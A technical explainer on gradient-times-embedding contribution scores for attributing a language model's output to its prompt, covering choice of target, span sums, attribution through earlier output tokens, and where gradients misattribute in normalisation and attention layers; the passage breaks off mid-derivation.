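# Gradient-times-embedding contribution scores for attributing a language model's output to its context

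## What the scores are for, and the background needed to read them

Context attribution means measuring how much each part of a language model's prompt influenced a given piece of its output. A contribution score is one such measurement for a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit. Each token enters the model as a vector called an embedding. The token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the model's output scores with respect to that embedding. One forward and one backward run of the model give the scores for all tokens, so the method is practical even for long prompts.

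A long prompt usually mixes several kinds of text, such as instructions, worked examples, a document and a question, and the answer alone rarely shows which of them shaped it. LXT's *Quickstart*, the tutorial for a software library that computes contribution scores, gives a small example. Its prompt contains a passage on the history of climbing Mount Everest, the question "How high did they climb in 1922?", and the start of a reply that breaks off after "the 1922 expedition reached 8,". The passage gives the height as 8,320 metres, so the model should continue with "320". But the passage also mentions 8,595 metres for a climb in 1952, and Everest is famous enough that a model might have learned the right figure in training and hardly need the passage. Attribution is an attempt to tell these cases apart. It also applies to wrong answers. GPT-2, an older model, gets the number wrong in the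 same tutorial, and the scores are then computed for the wrong number.

The results can surprise whoever wrote the prompt. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a model four short film reviews with their ratings as examples and asked it to rate a fifth, plainly favourable review. They measured each example's influence by leaving out different combinations of examples. All four examples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive", and a positive review lowered it most.

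### Inside the model

The models discussed here are mostly decoder-only transformers, the design used by GPT and Llama. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's parts in the order the model computes them, which is useful here because gradients are computed through the same parts in reverse.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token need not be a whole word; Miglani and colleagues give the example of "spending" split into "sp" and "ending". Each token in the vocabulary has an integer ID and a row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's input embedding, a vector of values learned during training.

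At the other end, the model produces one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Each output token therefore has its own logits, and its context includes any tokens already generated.

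The model turns embeddings into logits through a stack of layers. For each position in the text, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the input embedding. Each layer adds to this vector through an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. From the vector at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns these products into attention weights that add up to one. The head's output is the sum of the values under those weights:

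$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A token can thus matter through its value, which supplies content, and through its key, which helps determine how much weight that content gets. In the Everest prompt, the token "1922" in the passage may well matter mostly through its key, by drawing attention to the right sentence, while the digits after it supply the answer.

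The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Normalisation layers, which in current models come before each block, keep the vectors at a steady scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while the RMSNorm used in the Llama models only divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits.

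*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons not to read attribution directly from attention weights. It proves that once a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output, so the weights a model uses have no unique meaning. It also measures how much the vector at each position mixes information from different tokens. In BERT, an earlier transformer with twelve layers, the token at a given position accounted for a median of 30.6% of that position's vector after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. These percentages are computed from gradients and share whatever faults gradients have, but the mixing itself is hard to doubt. So in the upper layers, a large weight on the position of "1922" is a weight on a mixture of many tokens.

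### Gradients, and why they are taken at the embedding

A derivative is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. A gradient collects the derivatives with respect to several numbers. For example, the gradient of $3x_1 - 2x_2$ is $(3, -2)$. In attribution, the target is the number whose change we want to measure, such as the logit of "320" at the last position of the Everest prompt. The gradient of that logit with respect to one token's embedding is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the embedding.

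Software computes the gradient in a backward pass. It records each operation during the forward run, then works back through the record from the target to the embeddings, multiplying by each operation's local derivative using the chain rule. Developers train models with the same procedure, but they compute the gradient with respect to the model's weights so that they can adjust them, whereas attribution leaves the weights fixed.

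A gradient can't be taken with respect to a token's integer number, because the number is only a label. Nothing lies between token 500 and token 501, so a small change in the number has no meaning, and the step from number to table row has no derivative. PyTorch, the library that most of this software uses, does not compute gradients for integers. The code in LXT therefore looks up the embeddings first, turns on gradient tracking for them, and passes them to the model in place of the token numbers.

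The gradient at an embedding describes how the model's output responds to tiny changes in that vector, but someone who asks whether a sentence in the prompt mattered usually wants to know how the output would differ without the sentence.

### Three families of method

Gradient methods use the unmodified backward pass. Some measure a token's importance by the size of the gradient at that token. Others multiply the gradient by the embedding, which gives the ordinary score, called Gradient×Input in the literature. More elaborate variants reduce noise by averaging gradients over many altered copies of the input, which requires a backward pass for each copy.

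Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the target logit and distributes it backward through the network. Fixed rules divide each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each one contributed. Ideally the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so that the tokens' relevances add up to the logit. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the main difference from gradients is that LRP divides up the logit itself, while a gradient only describes how the logit would respond to a slight disturbance. To do this, LRP has to simplify the model by treating some nonlinear parts as if they were linear.

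The remaining methods remove or replace text and run the model again. Leave-one-out, the simplest, removes one part at a time and records the change in the output's probability. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, and it comes closest to answering the question people ask. But it needs a new run for every part, and the altered text may be unnatural. Miglani and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a man in Palm Coast, Florida. After changing only the token "Palm", the text may not name a city in Florida, so the change in probability may come more from the odd text than from the missing information. Removing parts one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If a prompt states a fact twice, deleting only one of the statements may not change the output's probability.

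### How the method came about

The gradient methods came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. They therefore used the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel to measure its importance. They note that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010.

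*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to word embeddings, both in sentiment classifiers and in a model that generates a sentence word by word. It also reported a failure on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", where a simple recurrent network had its large gradients on the second clause. The network rated the whole sentence very negative but the second clause alone positive, so the negative rating must have come from the first clause, where the gradients were small.

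Multiplying the gradient by the embedding is in fact slightly older than this. In June 2014 Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, scored the sentences of film reviews by multiplying the gradient with the network's internal vector for each sentence. That December Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived the form for single words. Write a word as a list with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Looking up the embedding then amounts to multiplying the embedding matrix by this list, which does have a derivative, and the derivative at the 1 is the dot product of the word's embedding with the gradient that arrives there. The product therefore measures sensitivity to the word's presence, which the gradient at separate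 coordinates does not. Their version differs in two details from the score in use today: they took the absolute value, and they differentiated the loss for a deliberately reversed label instead of a logit. It worked well for picking sentences. A separate classifier reached 83.04% accuracy on full reviews, 82.84% on the top-scoring fifth of the sentences, and 73.20% on a random fifth. (Later papers often date Simonyan's work to 2014, Denil's word-level paper to 2015 and Li's to 2016, a year after each first appeared.)

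Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP separately in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They defined it by the conservation requirement, with positive relevance as evidence for the classifier's decision and negative relevance as evidence against it. They acknowledged that conservation alone does not guarantee a useful explanation. Many sharing rules satisfy it, including one they construct that gives every pixel the same sign. In 2017 *What is relevant in a text document?* applied LRP to text classifiers.

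*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) connected the two lines of work by proving that LRP and Gradient×Input give identical results when a network is piecewise linear and the sharing rule counts the bias terms. LRP divides by a neuron's activation at one layer and multiplies by the same activation at the next, so the intermediate values cancel, leaving input times gradient. The paper proposed using DeepLIFT rather than Gradient×Input. On a network that had to detect two DNA patterns occurring together, DeepLIFT found both patterns, while Gradient×Input missed one.

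A transformer is not piecewise linear. The softmax, the multiplication of attention weights by values and the division inside normalisation all break the equivalence, so LRP needed new rules for them. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the transformer, but only to rank attention heads, and stopped the propagation before it reached the input tokens. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues found that existing methods can severely violate conservation in transformers. Their remedy was to detach the attention weights and the standard deviation in the normalisation layers, which means treating them as constants in the backward pass while keeping their values in the forward pass.

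With the attention weights held constant, no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so a token that mattered by directing attention gets no credit for it. Achtibat and colleagues fixed this in 2024 with AttnLRP, a variant that also sends relevance through the attention weights. Their software replaced PyTorch's backward function for every layer in the network. The following year Arras and colleagues showed that the same dot product of embedding and gradient gives the AttnLRP relevances if one changes the gradient at selected layers and leaves most of the backward pass alone. LXT now offers this modified score as a more efficient way to compute the original AttnLRP result. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the approach outside language, to estimate which inputs drive a forecasting model's predictions.

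## Defining the score and choosing what to explain

The definition here comes from *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* by Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), a study of machine translation. The researchers asked language models to translate English sentences into German, Greek, Italian and Spanish, using gender-neutral wording wherever the English leaves a person's gender open. The models first wrote a label, "gendered" or "neutral", and then the translation. The researchers wanted to know which parts of a long prompt mattered for the label and which for the translation, so they needed a score that could cover several output tokens at once.

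### From one logit to an output span

Write $e_i$ for the input embedding of the token at position $i$, a vector of $N$ numbers, and $\ell_j$ for the logit of the output token at position $j$. The definition starts from the gradient of that logit with respect to that embedding:

$$\nabla_{e_i}\ell_j = \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial e_i} \in \mathbb{R}^N$$

The symbol $\ell_j$ is less simple than it looks. Among the logits for the whole vocabulary, it stands for only one, that of the token that the model actually wrote at position $j$. The model also computes it one position earlier, because the vector at each position serves to predict the next token. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, write this shift out in their formula. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $z^{(j-1)}$ is the list of logits computed at position $j-1$, then

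$$\ell_j = z^{(j-1)}_{x_j}$$

In the Everest prompt, which breaks off after "reached 8,", the logit of "320" therefore comes from the position of the final comma. Code that reads the logits at position $j$ instead will run without an error, but it will explain how likely the model was to write "320" a second time. The tutorial code in LXT takes the largest logit at the last position. That works if the software always picks the most probable token, but a sampled token may have ranked lower, so the code has to look up that token's logit.

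For an output span from position $a$ to position $b$, both included, the target is the sum of the logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{a:b} = \sum_{j=a}^{b} \ell_j, \qquad \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}_{a:b} = \sum_{j=a}^{b} \nabla_{e_i}\ell_j$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the software can add up the logits first and run a single backward pass from the total. A translation of fifty tokens takes one backward pass instead of fifty. The contribution score of token $i$ to the span is then

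$$s(i, a{:}b) = \left|\, e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}_{a:b} \,\right|$$

The absolute value keeps the size of a contribution and drops its direction. LXT's tutorial keeps the sign.

Because the absolute value comes after the sum, contributions within a span can cancel. A prompt token that contributes 2 to the logit of one word and −2 to the logit of the next gets a score of 0, although it affected both. A long span also mixes relevant words with irrelevant ones. Savoldi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis, which scored whole translations although gender usually shows in only a few words. The formula doesn't require the chosen positions to be adjacent, so in principle one could add up the logits of those few words alone. But deciding which words to include is difficult, since a neutral translation may rephrase several separate parts of a sentence.

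A small example shows how the dot product behaves. Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates. The first token has the embedding $(1, 2)$ and the gradient $(0.5, -0.25)$; the second has the embedding $(3, -1)$ and the gradient $(0.2, 0.4)$. Their scores are

$$|1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times (-0.25)| = 0, \qquad |3 \times 0.2 + (-1) \times 0.4| = 0.2$$

Some methods measure importance by the length of the gradient. The two lengths here are about 0.56 and 0.45, which puts the tokens in the opposite order. The length measures how strongly the target responds to a small step in the most effective direction, while the dot product only counts the response along the embedding. The first token's gradient is at right angles to its embedding, so making that embedding slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the target, even though the model is quite sensitive to changes in other directions.

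### One formula, two scores

Savoldi and colleagues published modified scores, although their formula, read literally, defines the ordinary score, which uses the model's true gradient. They used the LXT library, which replaces some of the model's code before the backward pass runs. PyTorch stores the result of this changed backward pass where it normally stores the gradient, and the last step of the program multiplies that result by the embedding. The symbol $\nabla$ in their formula therefore stands for the result of the changed backward pass, not the derivative of the logit.

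This is easy to miss because the model's outputs are the same with or without the patch. Someone who implements the formula without patching the model will get ordinary scores. A paper's formula alone doesn't show which score it reports, so readers have to check its description of the software or look at the code. For example, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) print nearly the same dot product in *ABLE*, but state in the text that they mean the ordinary score.

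As with the ordinary score, one backward pass from a sum through the changed layers gives the sum of the separate results, because each changed layer still only multiplies the incoming gradient by numbers fixed in the forward run. However, only the ordinary score can be interpreted as an estimated effect, as described next, because that interpretation needs the true derivative.

### What the ordinary score estimates

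If the embedding of token $i$ changes by a small vector $\delta$ while all other embeddings stay as they are, a target $f$ changes by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$. This is the first-order Taylor approximation. Replacing the embedding with zeros amounts to the change $\delta = -e_i$, which gives

$$f(e_i) - f(0) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary signed score. A positive score estimates how far the target would fall if we replaced the token's embedding with zeros, and a negative score estimates how far it would rise. In the example above, shrinking the second embedding by a tenth, to $(2.7, -0.9)$, lowers the target by about 0.02. If the target kept falling at this rate until the embedding reached zero, the total drop would be 0.2, which is the score.

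But the gradient may change between a real embedding and zero, which are far apart. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$ and $x = 2$, the derivative is 4 and the score is 8, but the actual difference between $f(2)$ and $f(0)$ is 4. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises this as a general objection to gradient methods. A gradient predicts the effect of removing a word only if the model is close to linear over the whole distance, and ordinary training does nothing to make it so. The gradient also doesn't show where the approximation fails. One can check it for a few tokens by setting their embeddings to zero and running the model again, but this loses the gradient's speed advantage.

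Even an exact value of $f(0)$ would be hard to interpret, because it is doubtful that zero represents an absent token. During training, every position holds a row of the embedding matrix, never a vector of zeros. Madsen and colleagues point out that an autoregressive model, which generates text token by token from left to right, was therefore never trained to treat zeros as missing information.

In the first layer of a Llama model, normalising a vector of zeros leaves it at zero, and so does multiplying it by the query, key and value matrices. The key's dot product with any query is therefore 0. But the softmax exponentiates these products, and $e^0 = 1$, so the position still receives some attention, which a deleted token would not. Its query is also zero, so it gives equal weight to every position up to and including its own. The attention block therefore fills it with an average of the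 preceding text, which the position carries into the second layer.

Other reference points are possible. For a reference vector $r$, the same approximation gives

$$f(e_i) - f(r) \approx (e_i - r) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$$

and the choice of $r$ can matter a great deal. The first token in the example scored 0 against a reference of zeros. If the reference is the embedding of some other word, say $(2, 1)$, the result is −0.75, which means that this other word would raise the target by about 0.75. So a score of zero does not show that the model would have done the same with a different word in that place.

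Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem by training a different kind of model, Steerling-8B, which learned to fill in tokens replaced by a special mask token. Its mask embedding therefore has a learned meaning of "no information here" and can serve as $r$. They work at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, so the argument favours their product, but the point about zeros doesn't depend on that. The mask embedding is little help to people who use GPT or Llama, which have no such token. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a separate paper by co-author Giang Nguyen, uses an all-zeros reference for a standard autoregressive model.

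*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats a token as omitted when its position could hold any token in the vocabulary. The prompt keeps its length and needs no mask. The comparison then uses only the model's existing token embeddings, although many of the resulting texts would be nonsense. A rough gradient version would need no further runs of the model, because under the linear approximation, averaging the effects of many replacement tokens gives the same answer as using their average embedding as $r$. It would still be subject to the approximation's error.

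### Logits, probabilities and differences between logits

The formula works for any target that is a single number, and different targets can rank the same prompt tokens differently. Suppose the Everest prompt had only three possible continuations: "320" with a probability of 0.90, "595" (from the 1952 climb) with 0.09, and one other token with 0.01. Suppose also that the word "reached" has a signed score of 2 for the logit of "320", 2 for that of "595" and 0 for the third, and that "1922" has scores of 1, −1 and 0. With these invented figures, the results for three common targets are:

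| Target | "reached" | "1922" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "320" | 2 | 1 |
| Log-probability of "320" | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Logit of "320" minus logit of "595" | 0 | 2 |

The plain logit gives the higher score to "reached", even though that word supports both heights equally and does nothing to decide between them.

This happens because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, even if that amount depends on the prompt. Suppose a second model is identical to the first except that it adds $v \cdot e_i$ to every logit, for some fixed vector $v$. The two models always produce the same probabilities, but in the second model the gradient of each logit with respect to $e_i$ contains an extra $v$, which changes the signed score of token $i$ by $v \cdot e_i$. With the embedding $(3, -1)$ from the earlier example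 and $v = (1, 1)$, the score goes from 0.2 to 2.2.

Training does not remove this ambiguity, since the training loss also depends only on the probabilities. According to LXT's tutorial, GPT-2's logits are mostly negative, even for the token that the model ranks first. AttnLRP divides the logit among the input tokens, so their scores have a negative total when the logit is negative. The tutorial warns that this can reverse the signs of the whole heatmap, especially for short prompts.

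One way out is to use the logarithm of the output token's probability. With $y$ for the output token and $k$ running over the vocabulary,

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

Any vector $v$ that has been added to all the logit gradients now cancels, because the probabilities add up to one. Separating $y$ from its rivals gives a more telling form:

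$$\nabla \log p_y = (1 - p_y)\left(\nabla z_y - \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_y}\, \nabla z_k\right)$$

The term in large brackets compares the gradient of the output token's logit with an average of the other tokens' logit gradients, weighted toward the more probable tokens. The factor in front is the total probability the model gives to all other tokens. As $p_y$ approaches 1, this factor approaches zero, and so does the gradient unless the logit gradients grow to compensate.

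So the scores can be smallest where the prompt makes the model most certain of its output. If the passage makes the model 99.9% sure of "320", small changes to any embedding barely move the log-probability, and every token gets a score near zero, even though deleting the passage could change the answer completely. This may do little harm when explaining a single output token, because the factor $1 - p_y$ is the same for every prompt token and doesn't change their ranking. But in a sum over a span, the factor weights each output token's contribution. An output token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.999 gets 0.001, so the scores mostly describe the tokens the model was unsure about.

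In return, the log-probability gives the sum over a span a clear meaning. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the sum of the log-probabilities is the log-probability of the exact text. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its target, under the name of sequence log-probability. The sum of logits in Savoldi and colleagues' definition has no such reading. Written out for an output $y$ and a prompt $x$, it is

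$$\sum_{j=a}^{b} \ell_j = \log p(y \mid x) + \sum_{j=a}^{b} \log \sum_k e^{z^{(j-1)}_k}$$

No output of the model reveals the second term on the right. A prompt token can therefore get a high score for raising the logits overall without changing the probability of the translation. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

The target can also be text the model did not write. Wang and colleagues took 1,200 multiple-choice questions and computed a signed ordinary score for each question word paired with each possible answer, using the answer's log-probability as the target. They used the patterns of scores to compare 239 models rather than to explain single answers, but the same procedure can help with a single answer. For example, one could use it to look for the parts of the Everest passage that would support "595", even when the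 model writes "320".

The third kind of target is a difference between two logits. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig argued that asking why the model wrote a certain token is too broad, because the answer has to explain why the model preferred that token to every other token in the vocabulary, which mixes reasons of grammar with reasons of meaning. They proposed asking why the model wrote this token instead of a particular other one, and took the gradient of the difference between the two logits. With the dot product, the signed score for the difference is the score for one token minus the score for the other, so a word that supports both equally gets zero, as "reached" does in the table. Anything added to all logits cancels. The difference equals $\log(p_y / p_o)$, where $o$ is the other token, so its gradient does not have the factor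 $1 - p_y$ that makes the log-probability's gradient vanish.

The user now has to choose the rival token, and different rivals can give quite different scores. Comparing "320" with "595" tests whether the model found the right expedition, while comparing "320" with "metres" would mostly test whether it predicted a number at all. Tan and colleagues had to choose rivals when they applied the method to wrong answers from benchmarks of instruction-following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first output token at which the model left a correct path and a replacement that put it back on one. They also required the two tokens' logits to differ by more than 1, which corresponds to odds of more than about 2.7 to 1. Only about a fifth of the 926 failures qualified, ranging from 17% for agent tasks to 41% for mathematics problems. Even for these failures,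 where one token makes the difference, Tan and colleagues report that the scores were informative only in some cases.

A user with no particular alternative token in mind can compare the output token with the rest of the vocabulary, as LXT recommends for GPT-2. The backward pass starts with a weight of 1 on the chosen token's logit and $-1/N$ on every other logit, where $N$ is now the vocabulary size. The target is roughly the chosen logit minus the average of all logits. Adding the same constant to every logit barely changes this target, because the weights sum to only $1/N$, so the problem of negative logits goes away.

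This version is equivalent to explaining the softmax output only when the model gives all tokens about the same probability, although LXT describes the two as equivalent. As the formula above shows, the gradient of the log-probability has a weight of $1 - p_y$ on the chosen logit and $-p_k$ on each of the others. The gradient of the probability has these weights times $p_y$. When a few other tokens hold most of the remaining probability, the log-probability compares the chosen token mainly with those few, while LXT's version gives each of them no more weight than a random fragment of a word. LXT reports that its version works well in practice but that no one has benchmarked it yet.

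### Influence through earlier output tokens

Tokens that the model has already written can receive scores, just as prompt tokens can. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". For the target "noir", the words "Le chien est" get high scores because they make it likely that a suitable adjective comes next. But a person who asks where "noir" came from probably wants to know about "black". Someone who sees high scores on the model's own words and concludes that the prompt hardly mattered commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

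The model's own earlier output can receive a large share of the attribution. Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, answer 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each, and explained single output tokens with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference embedding to the real one. The earlier output tokens received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%.

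The mistake can lead someone to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the scores for it fall mostly on the words just before it in the summary. The scores show only what helped to predict that one token. They don't establish that the source document had nothing to do with the error, or that the fault lies in how the model continues its own text. To find out which part of the document led to the invention, Nguyen would hold the earlier output fixed and divide the attribution among only the document's tokens.

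Holding a token fixed means leaving it in the input at its actual value but giving it no score. With integrated gradients, this also changes the prompt's scores, because the fixed tokens no longer vary along the integration path. The prompt's contribution scores don't change, because the gradient at each embedding is already computed with all the other embeddings at their actual values. Leaving the earlier output out of the list therefore hides its scores without reassigning them to the prompt tokens that led to it.

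Suppose a question about the Everest passage asks which of the 1922 and 1952 expeditions climbed higher, and in what year, and the model answers "The Swiss expedition, in 1952". The heights in the passage determine the word "Swiss". After writing that word, the model can get the year from the passage's mention of the Swiss expedition, without using the heights. If the target is "1952" alone, the heights may therefore score close to zero, even though different heights might have led the model to name the British expedition and write "1922".

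The scores miss the prompt's influence on the choice of "Swiss" because choosing a token has no derivative, just as looking up its row in the embedding matrix has none. The backward pass from "1952" stops at the embedding of "Swiss", so the credit goes to "Swiss" and not to the parts of the prompt that led the model to choose it. When the model predicts "1952", it also uses the keys and values computed at the position of "Swiss", which contain information from the prompt above the first layer. The backward pass does follow this route to the prompt, provided the software runs the prompt and the output through the model together.

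This is a problem only when the target is just a later part of the output. The log-probability of the complete output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the earlier ones, so the heights get their credit in the term for "Swiss". Nguyen calls this span-level attribution. But the probability of "1952" given the prompt alone is an average over everything the model might have written before it, and no single backward pass computes that.

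In the study by Savoldi and colleagues, the model writes its label before the translation, so they treat the label as part of the context when they explain the translation. If an instruction in the prompt affects the translation only by making the model write "neutral" first, the scores attribute that effect to the label, not the instruction. The researchers also computed scores with the label as the target, so a reader can examine both steps, but no single score combines them.

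Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a way to join such steps. They argue that explanations of long outputs usually add up the prompt's direct scores for each output token, which loses the chain of reasoning in between. For each output token, their method scores every token in the prompt and the earlier output. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the shares for each output token add up to one. It then passes each earlier output token's share to the tokens it depended on, and so on back to the prompt.

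In the Everest example, suppose that "Swiss" owes 0.9 to the heights and 0.1 to the sentence about the Swiss expedition. Suppose that "1952" owes 0.7 to "Swiss", 0.1 directly to the heights and 0.2 directly to the sentence. The heights then receive $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73$ and the sentence receives $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27$. By direct scores alone, the sentence would have ranked first. For longer outputs, let $A$ be the matrix with the shares of each token in its row. The contributions over chains of every length add up to

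$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because every token depends only on earlier ones, so no chain can be longer than the text.

Walker and Ewetz compared this with the plain sum of direct scores on four Llama and Qwen models and three multi-step reasoning datasets. They report average improvements of up to 40% on measures of faithfulness and of agreement with known evidence, and a maximum of 134%. In one of their examples, a model lists facts from its prompt one after another. Both approaches link the second and third facts in the output to the matching sentences in the prompt, but only the graph also includes the sentence the model used for its first fact. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model kept track of what it had already written to avoid repeating it.

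Multiplying shares assumes that if the heights account for 90% of the score of "Swiss", they also account for 90% of the effect "Swiss" has on later output. That does not follow, because the model might have written "Swiss" without them. Walker and Ewetz accept this limitation and call the graph a structured abstraction rather than a direct account of the model's computation. They also drop negative scores, which make the sums unstable, so the graph leaves out tokens that lowered a word's score. The method needs signed scores as input because with absolute values, as in Savoldi and colleagues' definition, a token that lowered the score of "Swiss" would count as having supported it.

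The method also takes more computation, because the graph needs a separate list of scores for every output token and a single backward pass for the whole span is no longer enough. Walker and Ewetz reduce the computation by working with whole sentences instead of tokens. If the output is one token or one sentence long, there is nothing to pass on and the method gives the same result as the direct scores.

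## Where ordinary gradients misattribute inside a transformer

The ordinary score treats the whole model as if it were linear around the actual prompt. Some types of layer break this assumption in predictable ways, and computing the same score inside the network shows which ones. For a number $x_i$ that enters a layer, the ordinary score is $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, where $f$ is the target. If the layer's outputs are $y_j$, the chain rule links the scores on its two sides:

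$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali and colleagues treat this as an LRP sharing rule, which lets them test conservation one layer at a time by comparing the total score at a layer's inputs with the total at its outputs. If the totals agree at every layer, the token scores add up to the target. If they disagree at some layer, whatever reaches the target through that layer gets too much or too little weight compared with the rest.

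Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions settles several cases at once. Suppose that multiplying all of a layer's inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output $y$ by $t^k$. Then

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = k\,y$$

so the total at the inputs is $k$ times the total at the outputs. A linear layer without a bias has $k = 1$ and conserves the total. So does ReLU, the activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, and this is why the ordinary score agrees with LRP on piecewise linear networks. Normalisation has $k = 0$, and multiplying two computed quantities has $k = 2$.

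### Normalisation

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so doubling the vector leaves the output as it was. The scores at the layer's input therefore add up to zero, whatever the output is. (This ignores any bias and the stabiliser, a tiny constant that keeps the layer from dividing by zero.)

Take the vector $(3, 4)$, leave out the learned gain, and let the target be the first coordinate of the output. The root mean square is $r = \sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.536$ and the output is $3/r \approx 0.849$. The derivatives are

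$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{r} - \frac{x_1^2}{2r^3} \approx 0.181, \qquad \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{x_1 x_2}{2r^3} \approx -0.136$$

and multiplying them by 3 and 4 gives scores of +0.543 and −0.543.

The negative score is reasonable because a larger second coordinate raises the root mean square, which shrinks the first coordinate of the output. Replacing the 4 with 0 would raise the output by 0.566, close to the predicted 0.543. The problem is that the scores sum to zero, although the output of 0.849 came entirely from these two numbers.

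For LayerNorm, *XAI for Transformers* gives the exact result with the stabiliser $\epsilon$ included:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \operatorname{Var}[x]}\,\sum_j R(y_j)$$

With a variance of 1 and a stabiliser of 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the total gets through. Ali and colleagues call this a relevance collapse.

The collapse removes some routes from a token's score but doesn't push the whole score to zero, because the residual stream also carries each vector past the attention and MLP blocks without normalising it. In a Llama model, the first attention block reads each embedding only after RMSNorm, so making an embedding slightly longer or shorter leaves that block's queries, keys and values almost unchanged. The dot product measures the response to this kind of change. The ordinary score therefore comes from the copy of the embedding that bypasses the block,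 and gives the token almost no credit for anything the block reads from it.

### Products and attention heads

Suppose an attention weight $a = 0.5$ multiplies a value $v = 4$ to give $z = 2$. The derivative is 4 with respect to $a$ and 0.5 with respect to $v$. Multiplying each factor by its derivative gives a score of 2, so the two scores total 4, twice the output. Each score is correct for that factor alone, since setting either factor to zero would remove the entire output.

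The error is visible when the same input feeds both factors. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5. The query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180, but the gradient estimate of that drop is 360.

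They find such products in three places: queries multiply keys, attention weights multiply values, and in gated MLP blocks, which Llama uses, one projection of a vector multiplies another. The residual stream lets information skip any block, so some contributions pass through many products and others through few. This inflates tokens' scores by different amounts, which can change their ranking.

In an attention head, the product combines with the softmax. Write $m_{ij}$ for the scaled query–key product of positions $i$ and $j$, and $o_i$ for the head's output at position $i$. Leaving out the value matrix, which is an ordinary linear layer, Ali and colleagues prove that

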